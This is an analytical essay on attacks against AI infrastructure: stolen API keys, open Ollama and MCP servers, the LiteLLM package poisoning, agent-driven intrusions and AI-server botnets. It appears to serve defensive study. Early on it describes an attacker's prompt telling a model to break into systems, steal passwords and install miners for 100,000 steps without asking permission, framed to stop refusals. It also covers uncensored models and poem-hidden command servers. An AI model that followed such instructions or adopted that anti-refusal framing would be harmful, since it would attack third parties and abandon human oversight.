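Some thieves use the stolen access themselves to run attack agents, like the one Sysdig saw connected to an open Ollama server in 2026. The owner pays for the model, and the attacker has no account that a provider could close.

Symantec, another security company, recorded a more detailed example that summer. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the attackers sent their full instructions to a Symantec decoy, apparently mistaking it for a live model. The instructions told the model to look for new targets, break in through common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. They also told it to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking permission. The request listed about 74 tools, including some for controlling a botnet.

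Much of the text was meant to stop the model from refusing. It presented reading other people's password files as routine development work and told the model to play a companion devoted to the operator. An attacker who controls the server could instead install an altered model that doesn't refuse. Some visitors to the decoys that Elzer and colleagues ran tried to do this.

The decoy recorded only the plan. It had no model behind it, so it can't show whether a real model would have obeyed or how far the agent would have got. Symantec logged more than 127,000 requests in the same period, mostly searches for models or configuration files and attempts with stolen keys. Elzer and colleagues saw no attacks on third parties in 84 days, but their decoys couldn't give attackers useful answers either. Together, the reports show that people run attack tools on stolen models, but not how many do.

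Thieves still use an older way of making money from other people's computers, which is to mine cryptocurrency on them. A day after the first request, someone using another address asked Symantec's decoy to decode a string of text that hid a script for installing mining software. The script seemed to be meant for servers that manage cameras. It would have been useless against a bare model server, where the model can only send back text, but dangerous if the model belonged to an agent that could run commands. The attack agent would have installed miners on the machines it broke into, so the stolen model would have helped the thieves find computers to mine on.

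Google expects criminals to prioritize LLMjacking over mining from now on. Mining earns a little at a time from each machine, whereas a key to a large commercial account can provide a great deal of saleable usage within hours. The choice is less clear for an attacker who has found only the boat-parts firm's office computer, because its small model would be hard to sell but its graphics card could still be used for mining.

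### How fast a leaked key stops working

Providers can cancel a leaked key themselves. Google and Microsoft automatically disable keys they find in public, warn the owner, or both. GitHub blocks many keys before a developer can publish them, but keys from new AI companies often get past its filter. GitGuardian says this is why it found 113,000 DeepSeek keys in 2025.

The website study partly tests how well cancellation works. Demir and colleagues found 1,037 apparent OpenAI keys, of which 856 no longer worked, and they believe that most of those had once been real. So either OpenAI or the owners had cancelled most of the keys that were still publicly visible. The study doesn't show how long that took or how much thieves had spent by then. Across all 14 services, the working credentials had been public for 12 months on average. OpenAI's had been public for less time, partly because its service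 is newer.

Demir and colleagues then emailed the owners and checked every day. After two weeks, the number of exposed credentials on the websites had fallen by half, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without cancelling it, which was common among owners of OpenAI keys. Deleting a key from the page protects very little, because old copies of the page survive in archives and a thief may already have saved the key. After almost six months, 660 of the credentials still worked.

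Cancelling the leaked key may not be enough if the thief has already used it to get further in. One intruder in Google's report kept creating new accounts inside the victim's cloud service and deleting them soon afterwards, while watching the billing page to see how much the victim owed. Cancelling the first key would have left the intruder with others.

A fast response matters. Unit 42 saw thieves using stolen credentials in a relay within minutes, and at the rate of the Jet Night case, each hour of delay costs the victim about $125,000.

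## Do attackers really prefer the weakest operators?

Weakly protected operators probably suffer most from attacks that take almost no effort to repeat, but that doesn't show that attackers seek them out. Someone who tries every server on the internet and gets into only the open ones ends up with nearly the same victims as someone who picks open servers from a list. Attacks that take substantial effort often hit well-defended organisations that have something valuable, and attackers tend to get in through a weaker supplier or connection.

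### When an attack pays

A criminal who wants money has a reason to attack when pV > c, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of success and c is the cost of trying.

Suppose a month's use of the graphics card in the boat-parts firm's rented machine is worth $20 to a thief, and each automated attempt to use a server costs 0.1 cents. If the firm's Ollama server is open, an attempt might work half the time, since some open servers never answer. The attempt is then worth $10 on average, ten thousand times its cost. If the firm puts a login with a long random password in front of the server, an attempt might work once in 100,000 times, through some unknown flaw. It is then worth 0.02 cents on average, less than it costs.

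The sums are different for an intruder who works by hand, at perhaps $500 for a day of skilled labour:

| Target and method | Chance of success | Value | Average return | Cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open server, automated | 50% | $20 | $10 | $0.001 | Yes |
| Same server behind a login, automated | 1 in 100,000 | $20 | $0.0002 | $0.001 | No |
| Open server, by hand | 100% | $20 | $20 | $500 | No |
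| Large company with good defences, by hand | 1% | $1 million | $10,000 | $500 | Yes |

These numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern holds for a wide range of other values. The weakest and strongest targets are both worth attacking, but by different methods.

Florêncio and Herley (2011) use this kind of reasoning in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year. They argue that an attacker who goes after everyone at once has to make a profit across all the people tried. This makes the attacker's problem harder than it appears in security advice, which often assumes that a defence fails at its weakest link. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts are worth.

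Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that such an attacker therefore needs either an attack whose cost hardly grows with the number of targets or a cheap way to find the targets worth attacking. Open model servers meet both conditions. A scan finds them, and their first reply usually shows what they are.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* deals with the opposite case, an attacker who has to spend effort on each victim. This attacker reaches far fewer people and can compete only by choosing victims of above-average value, which works if the value is visible from outside and a few victims hold most of it. A bank or an AI company meets both conditions, while a fifteen-person firm that sells boat parts meets neither.

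The argument assumes an attacker who wants a profit. A government that wants secrets may accept costs that no thief would.

The answer also depends on the cost of an attack, which has fallen since these papers appeared. An AI agent can look up a dog's name for a few cents, and it can do some of the intruder's daily work too. Suppose the boat-parts firm's customer list is worth $1,000 and a careful attempt on its protected server succeeds one time in a hundred. The average return is $10, so nobody would spend a day's work worth $500 on it. If an agent does the same work for $5, the attack is profitable, and a thief who runs the agent on somebody else's model avoids even that cost. Cheaper attacks therefore make more protected operators worth attacking, and small firms that relied on being too much trouble are less safe.

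### Trying everyone and choosing the weak

Now suppose there are a million servers, of which 10,000 are open, and the prices of the automated attack stay the same. One thief tries all million, while a second gets a list of the open ones from a search engine for internet-connected machines and tries only those.

| | Tries every server | Tries only the listed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on protected servers | 990,000 | 0 |
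| Open servers taken over | 5,000 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 |
| Protected servers taken over | About 10 of 990,000 | 0 |
| Cost of the attempts | $1,000 | $10 |
| Value of the servers taken | About $100,200 | $100,000 |

The first thief has no preference, while the second targets only weak servers. Yet a survey would find about 5,010 victims in the first case and 5,000 in the second, almost all of them with open servers. Real records of harm are too rough to show a difference of ten. The two thieves could be told apart only by the logs of the protected servers, where only the first thief would appear.

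The difference affects how long a careful operator has to fix a mistake. If thieves try everyone, the boat-parts firm's protected server gets attempts every day, and a thief will notice if an employee switches off the login for an afternoon. If thieves work from lists, the firm has until the next list update to switch it back on.

Visits to decoys don't settle whether attackers more often choose their targets or try every address. Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys, and a program that tries every address should have found all of them. Only 8.27% of the visiting addresses contacted all four, and 65.38% contacted just one. Some of these visitors may have been choosing, but, as the researchers note, someone who scans the whole internet from hundreds of addresses, with each covering a part, would produce the same figures. There is good evidence for both methods. In the Bizarre Bazaar campaign,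 described earlier, some machines scanned broadly and others came back hours later to test what the scans had found.

### The missing comparison group

To say that weak protection raises the risk of attack, a researcher needs a relative risk. This is the share of unprotected servers that strangers attacked, divided by the share of protected servers that strangers attacked. For the first share there is the Rapid7 scan, which found strangers' traces on 54.8% of open Ollama servers. The scan has nothing to offer for the second, because a login that keeps strangers from reading a server's model list also keeps researchers from reading it. The answer depends entirely on the missing number:

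| Share of protected servers with traces, if it were | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 110 |
| 5% | 11 |
| 50% | 1.1 |

The true share is probably near the top of the table, since a stranger can't easily add a model to a server that refuses the request. That is a good reason to require a login, but it is weak evidence that attackers prefer servers without one, because a login makes adding a model harder whatever attackers prefer. Measuring preference requires counting attempts, and the missing number for attempts could be anything.

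Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys, and each received about 870 requests a day. All four were open, so there was no protected decoy to compare them with. If an otherwise identical decoy with a password had received as many requests, that would mean attackers pay no attention to protection, while far fewer requests would mean they care a great deal. Hammouchi and Lenzini imitated both open model servers and commercial services that ask for a key, but these are different products, so comparing them would mix up the effect of the login with the effect of the product.

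A matched pair of decoys, one open and one behind a login, would be most useful for showing what visitors do after they are first refused. First visits would look alike, because a scanner has to connect once to learn that there is a login. On the open decoys, about 66% of the pairs of one address and one decoy had more than one visit. If that share fell to 10% on the protected decoy, attackers would be leaving when they meet a login. If it stayed at 66%, they would be trying passwords or just repeating a script.

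Elzer and colleagues placed decoys on a university network and at a cloud company, and visitors' return patterns were very similar in both places. This is consistent with attackers caring little about who owns a server. But two locations are too few to rule out a preference, and neither address looked like a hospital or a bank.

### Studies that compare organisations

Better comparisons exist for computer security in general. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (USENIX Security, 2015), Liu and colleagues collected 258 measurements that an outsider can make of an organisation's network. Some recorded neglect, such as badly configured name servers, and others recorded existing trouble, such as spam coming from the organisation's machines. They trained a program on these measurements and more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents to forecast which organisations would have an incident. In testing,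 it flagged about 90% of those that did and about 10% of those that did not.

Calculating a relative risk from these two rates requires an assumption about how common incidents are. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 organisations have an incident. The program flags 90 of them, along with 990 that stay safe, so about 8.3% of the flagged organisations have an incident. Among the 8,920 it doesn't flag, ten do, or 0.11%. The flagged group's risk is about 74 times higher, although more than nine in ten of its members have no incident.

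That is strong evidence that visible problems are correlated with later breaches, but weaker evidence that attackers look for misconfigured machines. An organisation that neglects its name servers probably neglects other things too, and the intruder may have got in through one of those. Spam from an organisation's own machines can mean that somebody had already broken in before the forecast began. Public reports also over-represent large organisations, which have more to misconfigure.

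Insurers' data comes closer to testing this, because insurers know which customers had an exposed system and which of them lost money. In its 2024 claims report, the insurer Coalition found that policyholders with one kind of Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. Those with exposed Fortinet devices were about twice as likely. Coalition also sells security services, and companies that own such devices may differ from other customers in size. Still, its data compares customers of the same insurer, which decoy studies can't do.

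The insurance figures cover firewalls, not model servers. I expect the ratio for an open Ollama server to be higher for misuse of the machine and lower for insured losses, because stolen computing time rarely leads to a claim.

### The intruder who moved on

The most direct evidence of a preference comes from Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). It describes a Russian-speaking attacker, either one person or a small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker scanned for management pages left open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. AWS saw no use of any software flaw in the firewalls. Multi-factor authentication would have stopped this method.

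AWS states that when the attacker met strong defences, they "moved on to softer targets rather than persisting". The evidence for this is unusually good, because the attacker had left plans, notes and stolen files on a server that anyone could read. The notes record repeated failures because the owner had installed the fix, had closed the port, or was running a version the attack didn't work on. The attacker wrote that one victim's important machines were "well-protected".

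The attacker had already broken into that victim's network through a weak firewall password, so the attacker sometimes moved on after getting inside. AWS would count a company with well-secured servers behind a poorly secured firewall as both a victim and a hard target.

The account fits an attacker who tries every target better than one who picks out weak ones. AWS describes the targeting as opportunistic mass scanning, with no interest in particular industries. The attacker moved on to weaker targets only after an attempt had failed, and did so for lack of skill. The attacker could run standard tools and had at least two commercial AI models to write programs and plan attacks, but couldn't fix an attack that went wrong. A more capable attacker, or the same one with a better model, might have kept trying the original target.

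The victims were not all small. AWS found groups of firewalls that seemed to belong to one large organisation, or to a company that manages networks for others. Once inside, the attacker went for the servers that hold backups, which AWS reads as possible preparation for ransomware. The attacker therefore picked weakly protected networks, then targeted the valuable machines inside them.

AWS doesn't say how many organisations the attacker tried and failed to enter. If the attacker breached 600 firewalls out of 6,000 tried, one in ten had a weak password, but if it tried 600,000, only one in a thousand did. The report can't be used to calculate a relative risk, for the same reason that the decoys can't. It also covers firewalls rather than AI agents or model servers. AWS sells security tools, but its main advice here was to close management pages, change passwords and require a second login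 step, none of which requires buying anything from AWS.

### A poisoned package

The strongest evidence against the claim is an attack on LiteLLM, a relay program that holds keys to many AI services. In March 2026, attackers tampered with its installation package. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that installing the package was enough to lose cloud keys, and links the theft to a tampered security scanner. It reports more than 2,500 affected organisations, including some of the world's largest. Netzwoche's *Hacker erbeuten mit gefälschter KI-Bibliothek Anmeldedaten bekannter Grosskonzerne* (2026) reports nearly 2,500 and says the archive the thieves leaked contains login details.

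None of the victims needed to have an open server, and their own defences made little difference. In terms of the earlier formula, the attackers paid the cost of compromising one project and collected the value from everyone who installed the result. If the work cost $50,000, that comes to $20 for each of 2,500 organisations. Good habits could even increase the risk, because an organisation that installs each new version on the day it appears is more likely to install a poisoned one than a hobbyist who updates twice a year.

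The attackers can fairly be said to have gone for the weakest link, a small software project that thousands of large companies rely on. But this doesn't show that attackers prefer the weakest operators. It supports a different claim, that attackers look for the weakest point in a chain of suppliers and the large companies at the end of it get hurt.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the LiteLLM theft led to a breach at Mercor, a contractor that handles data from AI companies. Outsiders then used what they learned from Mercor's data to reach Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted. The article calls this a breach of Anthropic, but it describes only unauthorised use of one model. It also repeats an allegation that LiteLLM's trouble began with fake security certifications from a supplier called Delve. That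 is hard to reconcile with TechRadar's account of a tampered scanner, although a worthless certificate could have hidden a weakness that the scanner then exposed.

### Mittwald and Chainstack

Mittwald, a German web host that many web agencies use, offered an MCP server so that customers could manage their websites through an AI assistant. An attacker used a flaw in that server to get into 56 customer projects. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) gives the company's timeline. The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October 2026. From 23 October they behaved like an ordinary customer, opening test accounts and trying simple tricks. On 27 October they registered another account and used the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed on 4 November and switched the server off.

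This attacker spent six days preparing and disguised the preparation as normal use. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, reports that after Mittwald closed the first route, attackers returned on the night before 12 November through a flaw in the company's website. Mittwald took the website offline, cut off customer logins again, and found no sign that the second attempt had reached its internal systems.

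Unlike an open Ollama server, the Mittwald server required an account, but anyone could get one. Session tokens leaked, so customers with strong passwords and a second login step were as exposed as careless ones. Only customers who had connected an AI assistant were at risk. If the boat-parts firm's web designer had connected one, the firm's website could have been one of the 56 without any mistake by the firm.

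Mittwald believes that the attacker used AI tools, because only seconds passed between some steps. Ordinary scripts are just as fast, though, and *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) found no other evidence of AI use. As of 13 November, Mittwald had not said whether the flaw was in its own code or in a shared MCP library. A library flaw would expose every other host that uses the library, however careful it was.

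A second case from the same month fits the claim much better. Chainstack, which runs servers for blockchain projects, had an MCP server in its test environment with no login and full administrator rights there. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) reports that the attacker later used stolen machine identities to enter parts of the live system and query a database of customers' names and email addresses. Scans count this kind of server, but they would have listed it only as an anonymous open server, probably taken for someone's experiment, while the people harmed were customers of an established company.

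### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, explains that Cathedral ran this test under a programme through which Anthropic lets outsiders look for flaws. The agents got in through sales, staff administration and IT software supplied by other companies. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's models. Anthropic says that they didn't reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

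Both sides of the argument can cite this case. Anthropic says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed before turning to the business tools (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The testers therefore left a hard target for a softer one. But they had picked Anthropic because it was prominent, and they looked for weakness only in the routes that led to it.

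When an attack takes real work, it seems to me that the attacker usually chooses a victim for its value and then looks for a weak way in. A thief with a scanner finds weak systems first and then looks for valuable ones among them, though some may not choose at all.

The two companies disagree about how serious the result was. Cathedral argued that ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the risk to national security and hadn't disclosed everything it did. Both have a commercial interest in their positions, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and Anthropic sells AI to businesses. The *Washington Post* asked Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, to read the draft report. According to the summary in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统*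 (2026), he thought the problem was real, outside applications are a difficulty for companies everywhere, and Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. The boat-parts firm may well use the same kinds of sales and payroll tools, but it has nobody watching them. A weak operator with the same security flaw would have suffered the same break-in but discovered it much later.

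### Spies

Spies choose victims for the information they hold. Chowdhary notes that in November 2025 Anthropic accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of using its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic said the targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that only a few break-ins succeeded. An attacker looking for missing logins would scan thousands of servers and would not end up with this short list.

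The list fits the economic argument. Each of these targets takes work, so the attacker needs victims of high and visible value. The one adjustment is that AI did much of the work. If agents keep reducing the work each attempt takes, the same attackers can target more organisations, and the additional ones will be less valuable and probably less well defended.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often strong operators suffer such attacks, because an intrusion at Anthropic makes news around the world, while a hobbyist whose graphics card is misused for a month is unlikely to report it. The single attack on LiteLLM reached about 2,500 organisations, not far below the 3,091 open Ollama servers on which Rapid7 found markers left by strangers. The LiteLLM attack could also do more harm, because leaked cloud keys can give an attacker access to a whole company's systems, while a marker may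 do no damage.

### Does protecting one operator endanger another?

If attackers do look for weak targets, an operator who adds a login might only send them to another operator. Criminologists call this displacement. In that case, the first operator gains at the expense of the others, and the total harm stays the same.

Something similar happened with British bank cards when banks replaced signatures with a chip and a PIN. Fraud in shops fell, as did losses from lost and stolen cards inside the country. The banks had expected this, but according to *The Iterated Weakest Link*, they hadn't foreseen how quickly fraudsters would change their methods. The fraudsters went on cloning British cards and withdrew the money from foreign cash machines that didn't yet check the chip.

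The classic test of the opposite outcome is a 1998 study of car theft by the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt. They looked at Lojack, a small hidden radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. A visible lock on the steering wheel may send a thief to the next car, but a thief can't tell which cars have a hidden tracker. Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in the large cities where Lojack became available, and that other crimes didn't rise noticeably. Lojack buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, and most of it went to people whose cars had no tracker.

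A login on a model server is more like the steering lock, because an attacker discovers it at the first refused request. But it diverts an attacker to a neighbour only if the attacker would otherwise have left that neighbour alone. An attacker who tries every server is already trying the neighbour's, so the boat-parts firm's login protects the firm without creating another victim.

Resale complicates this because the customers of a stolen-access marketplace want a certain amount of computing. If half of the open servers close, the seller can send the same requests to the other half, leaving fewer victims with more work on each machine. Sellers can also switch to stolen keys, as the card fraudsters switched to foreign cash machines. Thieves who mine cryptocurrency have less reason to do either, because they want every machine they can get and would already be running each one at full speed.

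Closing servers could also shrink the total by making attacks unprofitable. In the earlier example, trying a million servers costs $1,000 and 10,000 open ones yield $100,000, for a profit of $99,000, ignoring the few lucky guesses. With 1,000 open servers, the profit is $9,000. The profit falls elevenfold when the number of open servers falls tenfold, because the cost of searching stays the same. With 100 open servers, there is no profit.

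I doubt that logins alone will make it unprofitable to scan for open model servers. A tenth of a cent per server is a high estimate of the cost of a scan, since one rented machine can check a single port on every IPv4 address in about forty minutes. If that costs a few dollars, finding one open server worth $10 covers it. The profit argument applies better to attacks with a substantial cost per victim, such as an agent that spends an hour on each network.

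Measures that attackers can't see from outside, such as a spending limit on an AI account, would act more like the hidden tracker. A thief who finds a key can't easily tell whether it will stop at $50 or run to $1 million. In the earlier relay example, the seller took in about 5 cents for every dollar on the victim's bill. At that rate, a key with a $50 limit would bring in about $2.50. The more accounts have such limits, the less any untested key is worth, even one from an account without a limit.

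Decoys, which probably made up about half of the Ollama hosts in the Censys count, have some of the same effect, because a thief earns nothing from the time spent on one. But they are easier to detect than a tracker. A decoy with no model behind it can still do simple sums, as two of those that Elzer and colleagues ran could, but a question that requires reasoning will usually expose it. To pass that test, a decoy probably needs a working model, which makes it more expensive to run.

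## What do botnets of household devices teach?

In 2016 a botnet called Mirai took over as many as 600,000 home cameras, video recorders and routers, at first by trying a short list of factory passwords. Researchers measured its growth, and others later tested ways to clean up infected devices. Botnets of AI servers have since appeared, and they spread in much the same way.

### How Mirai spread

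*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, USENIX Security 2017) tracks the outbreak from August 2016 to February 2017, mainly by monitoring a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses. Nobody has a good reason to contact an unused address, so almost everything that arrives there comes from scanning. A quirk in Mirai's probes let the researchers tell them apart from other scans.

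A device infected with Mirai sent probes to random addresses, looking for Telnet, an old service for logging in to a machine remotely. If something answered, the device tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62, many of them factory defaults for particular cameras, recorders and routers. When a login worked, the device reported it to the attacker's server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then started scanning too. Mirai also shut down the login service it had come in through and killed rival malware, which kept other attackers out.

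The Mirai outbreak began on 1 August 2016 with a two-hour scan from one address at a hosting company. About forty minutes after the scan ended, 834 devices started scanning within one minute. Mirai had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours, and at first the number doubled every 75 minutes. In September the botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. Its operators used them to flood websites with traffic, including a flood of more than 600 gigabits per second against the security news site Krebs on Security. Most of the devices were weak on their own, scanning at less than 250 bytes per second.

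### Why a small share of weak devices was enough

Mirai skipped about 340 million addresses, which left about 3.95 billion to try. If 300,000 of these belonged to devices with a login on the list, that would be one address in 13,000, or 0.008%.

An infected device that scans at 250 bytes per second sends about five probes a second and finds a weak device every 44 minutes. It tries only 10 of the 62 logins, so it gets in about one time in six and infects a new device every four and a half hours. Each new victim also starts scanning, so the number of infected devices doubles about every three hours. One infected device could become 300,000 in a little over two days if growth didn't slow as weak devices ran out.

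The botnet actually doubled every 75 minutes, two and a half times faster than estimated. Some devices scanned much faster than 250 bytes per second, and there were probably more weak devices than the botnet held at any one time.

Mirai disappears when its host restarts, so the botnet can grow only if a typical device infects more than one other before somebody switches it off. In a later Dutch-led study, the median infection lasted 66 hours when nobody told the owner. With that figure, the calculation gives these results:

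| Weak devices | Share of addresses | Time to infect one more device | New victims in 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 4.5 hours | 15 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 130,000 | 45 hours | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1.3 million | 19 days | 0.15 |

The botnet stops growing if the number of weak devices falls to about 20,000, or to about 8,000 at the speed that Antonakakis and colleagues measured. Removing half of the weak devices would therefore halve the botnet's maximum size and slow its growth, but stopping its growth would take a reduction of more than 90%.

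A botnet could quickly find open Ollama servers even though only about 10,000 are open at any one time, because a server in a data centre can scan far faster than a camera. At 10,000 probes per second, less than 1% of what an ordinary one-gigabit connection allows, a hijacked server would find an open Ollama server about every 40 seconds.

### What reduced infections

Mirai peaked at 600,000 infected devices at the end of November 2016, after a new variant exploited a flaw in the remote-management service of home routers. By late February 2017 about 100,000 were left. Antonakakis and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the German telecom company Deutsche Telekom, which updated its customers' routers soon after the attack. The largest fall in any one network was at Telefónica Colombia, where the number of infected devices fell by 38,589, or 98.5%. This suggests some providers acted, though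 the data can't show what they did.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested what a broadband provider can do about infected devices. They found that 87.61% of Mirai-infected addresses were on home broadband networks and only 0.22% were at hosting companies, so the broadband provider is the one party that knows whose camera is infected and can reach the owner.

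They worked with a European provider with several million customers. When a report showed that a customer had a Mirai infection, the provider could quarantine the customer's connection. The customer could then reach only 41 websites, including online banking, webmail and a forum for elderly people, and any other page led to a notice about the infection. Customers could end the quarantine by filling in a form to say how they had fixed the problem. Otherwise it ended after 30 days.

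Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an email or no notice. They also followed customers of the provider's business service, who received no notices.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
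| Business service, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Email had no measurable effect. Quarantine had an effect, but the groups were small, and the gap between 92% and 74% is about seven customers in a group of 40. The difference in cleanup speed was statistically significant (p = 0.036).

The high cleanup rate among customers who were not notified is probably due in part to people unplugging their devices. Unplugging a device removes Mirai but leaves the password unchanged, so the researchers expected quick reinfection. In their laboratory, vulnerable devices were reinfected within minutes. But among 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier, only 5% were infected again in the next five months. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations for this low rate and found none satisfactory.

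Quarantine worked even though many customers misunderstood the problem. Some, for example, ran antivirus software on a PC to clean a camera. Quarantine's main weakness is that providers have little incentive to use it. It would not have stopped Mirai on its own, because in the calculation above, a device that stays infected for 26 hours still infects about six others.

Another experiment is closer to the case of an open model server. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) studied home customers whose servers, though not infected, let strangers use them to amplify floods of traffic. After quarantine, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% after an email and more than half with no notice. The last figure is high partly because many of the servers were visible only briefly. MCP servers also come and go within days, so a campaign to warn their operators would seem to succeed even if nobody read the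 warnings.

### Laws against factory passwords

California's law SB-327 took effect in January 2020. If people can log in to a connected device from outside its local network, the maker must either give each unit its own password or make the user set a new one before first use. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) regime has applied since April 2024. It bans universal default passwords on consumer devices and requires makers to publish a contact for reporting security problems and state how long they will provide updates.

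No well-known study has measured whether either law has reduced infections, and such a study would be hard to do. The laws apply to new products, while old cameras stay in use for years. A maker that changes its password system for California will probably sell the same model elsewhere, so there is no clean comparison group. Total infections can also rise for reasons a password rule doesn't address, such as flaws in router software. By the end of 2016, Mirai's variants had already added ways to infect devices without guessing passwords.

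Factory passwords are still a problem in equipment that these laws don't cover. DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* describes how attackers manipulated refrigeration controllers at hundreds of supermarkets in France and elsewhere in Europe in October and November 2026. Default logins and controllers left open to the internet made the attacks possible. Neither law covers commercial equipment already installed in France, so the attacks aren't evidence that the bans have failed.

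Device botnets are now larger than Mirai was. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0 over more than ten million infected Android devices, many of them cheap television boxes. Late that year Cloudflare, which protects websites from floods of traffic, estimated that the Aisuru botnet had one to four million devices. In January 2026 the security company Synthient estimated that Kimwolf had more than two million.

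Counts of infected devices depend on the counting method, as do counts of model servers. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai's probes come from 55.4 million IP addresses over seven months, about 90 times the number of infected devices at the botnet's peak, because the IP addresses of home devices change.

Kimwolf shows that a router does not always keep strangers out. It reached many devices through software that rents out a household's internet connection, which gave the attackers a path to other machines on the same network. If an employee of the boat-parts firm had such software on a laptop, attackers might be able to reach the office's Ollama server, even though the server never appears in a scan.

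### ShadowRay

The best-documented botnet of AI machines used Ray, a framework for spreading computing jobs across machines. Ray runs any job that a visitor to its control page submits, so the attackers didn't need a password or a bug. Vulnerability databases list this behaviour as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's developers dispute that it is a flaw, so there is no fixed version to install.

The security company Oligo reported the first campaign, which it called ShadowRay, in March 2024. Attackers had used open Ray servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which Oligo found in November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. To find servers that would run their commands, the attackers sent jobs across the internet that told each server to contact an address they were watching. Strangers have used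 the same trick on open Ollama servers.

A Ray cluster is a group of machines that share jobs. The attackers submitted a job for every machine in the cluster, and Ray delivered the malware to each one. To make the owners less likely to notice, the attackers limited the malware to about 60% of the available processing power and disguised it as normal system activity. The malware also killed other groups' mining programs. According to Oligo, the campaign spread by itself from one exposed cluster to the next.

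Infected machines fetched the latest version of the malware every 15 minutes from a project on GitLab, a code-hosting site. GitLab removed the project on 5 November, and by 10 November the attackers had a replacement on GitHub. After that project was removed on 17 November, they opened another the same day. The takedowns stopped updates for a few days at most and did not secure the open servers.

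Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count covers exposed servers whether or not they were hijacked, and they acknowledge that some are honeypots. Some of the growth may come from honeypots that researchers set up after the first campaign became well known.

In August 2026, Oligo Security linked the second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, to a group called TeamPCP, based on shared infrastructure, tools and behaviour going back to 2020. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* describes the campaign as the first known self-spreading botnet made of hijacked AI infrastructure. TeamPCP also poisoned the LiteLLM package in March 2026. If Oligo is right, the same group collected unprotected servers by scanning and reached large, better-protected companies through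 a supplier. A group's choice of victims can therefore depend on the method it is using.

### PoeLLM

Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, described a newer botnet in October 2026. Kapko (2026) reports in *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* that the malware had compromised more than 3,400 servers since April. The researchers called it PoeLLM because infected machines find their control server by reading a poem on GitHub. The malware takes four words from fixed places in the poem and looks up a number for each, and the four numbers form the server's internet address. The attacker can switch to another control server by changing those four words, and a reader without the malware would have no reason to suspect the poem.

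The team found PoeLLM in June while investigating a flaw in Ivanti's Sentry, a gateway for mobile devices that is unrelated to AI. A compromised gateway contacted an unfamiliar server and soon began scanning for other victims. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) reports that from May the attacker mostly scanned for the default ports of LiteLLM and Gotenberg, a program that converts documents to PDF. When a server looked vulnerable, another machine sent it a request that made it download the malware.

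In the sample that Black Lotus Labs analysed, the request went to LiteLLM's function for testing connections to MCP servers. The password stealer that Hammouchi and Lenzini caught in their decoy used the same function. The flaw is now catalogued as CVE-2026-42271, and a fix that LiteLLM released in April probably closed this route, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. The large-scale scanning began in May, so operators who updated promptly would probably have been safe.

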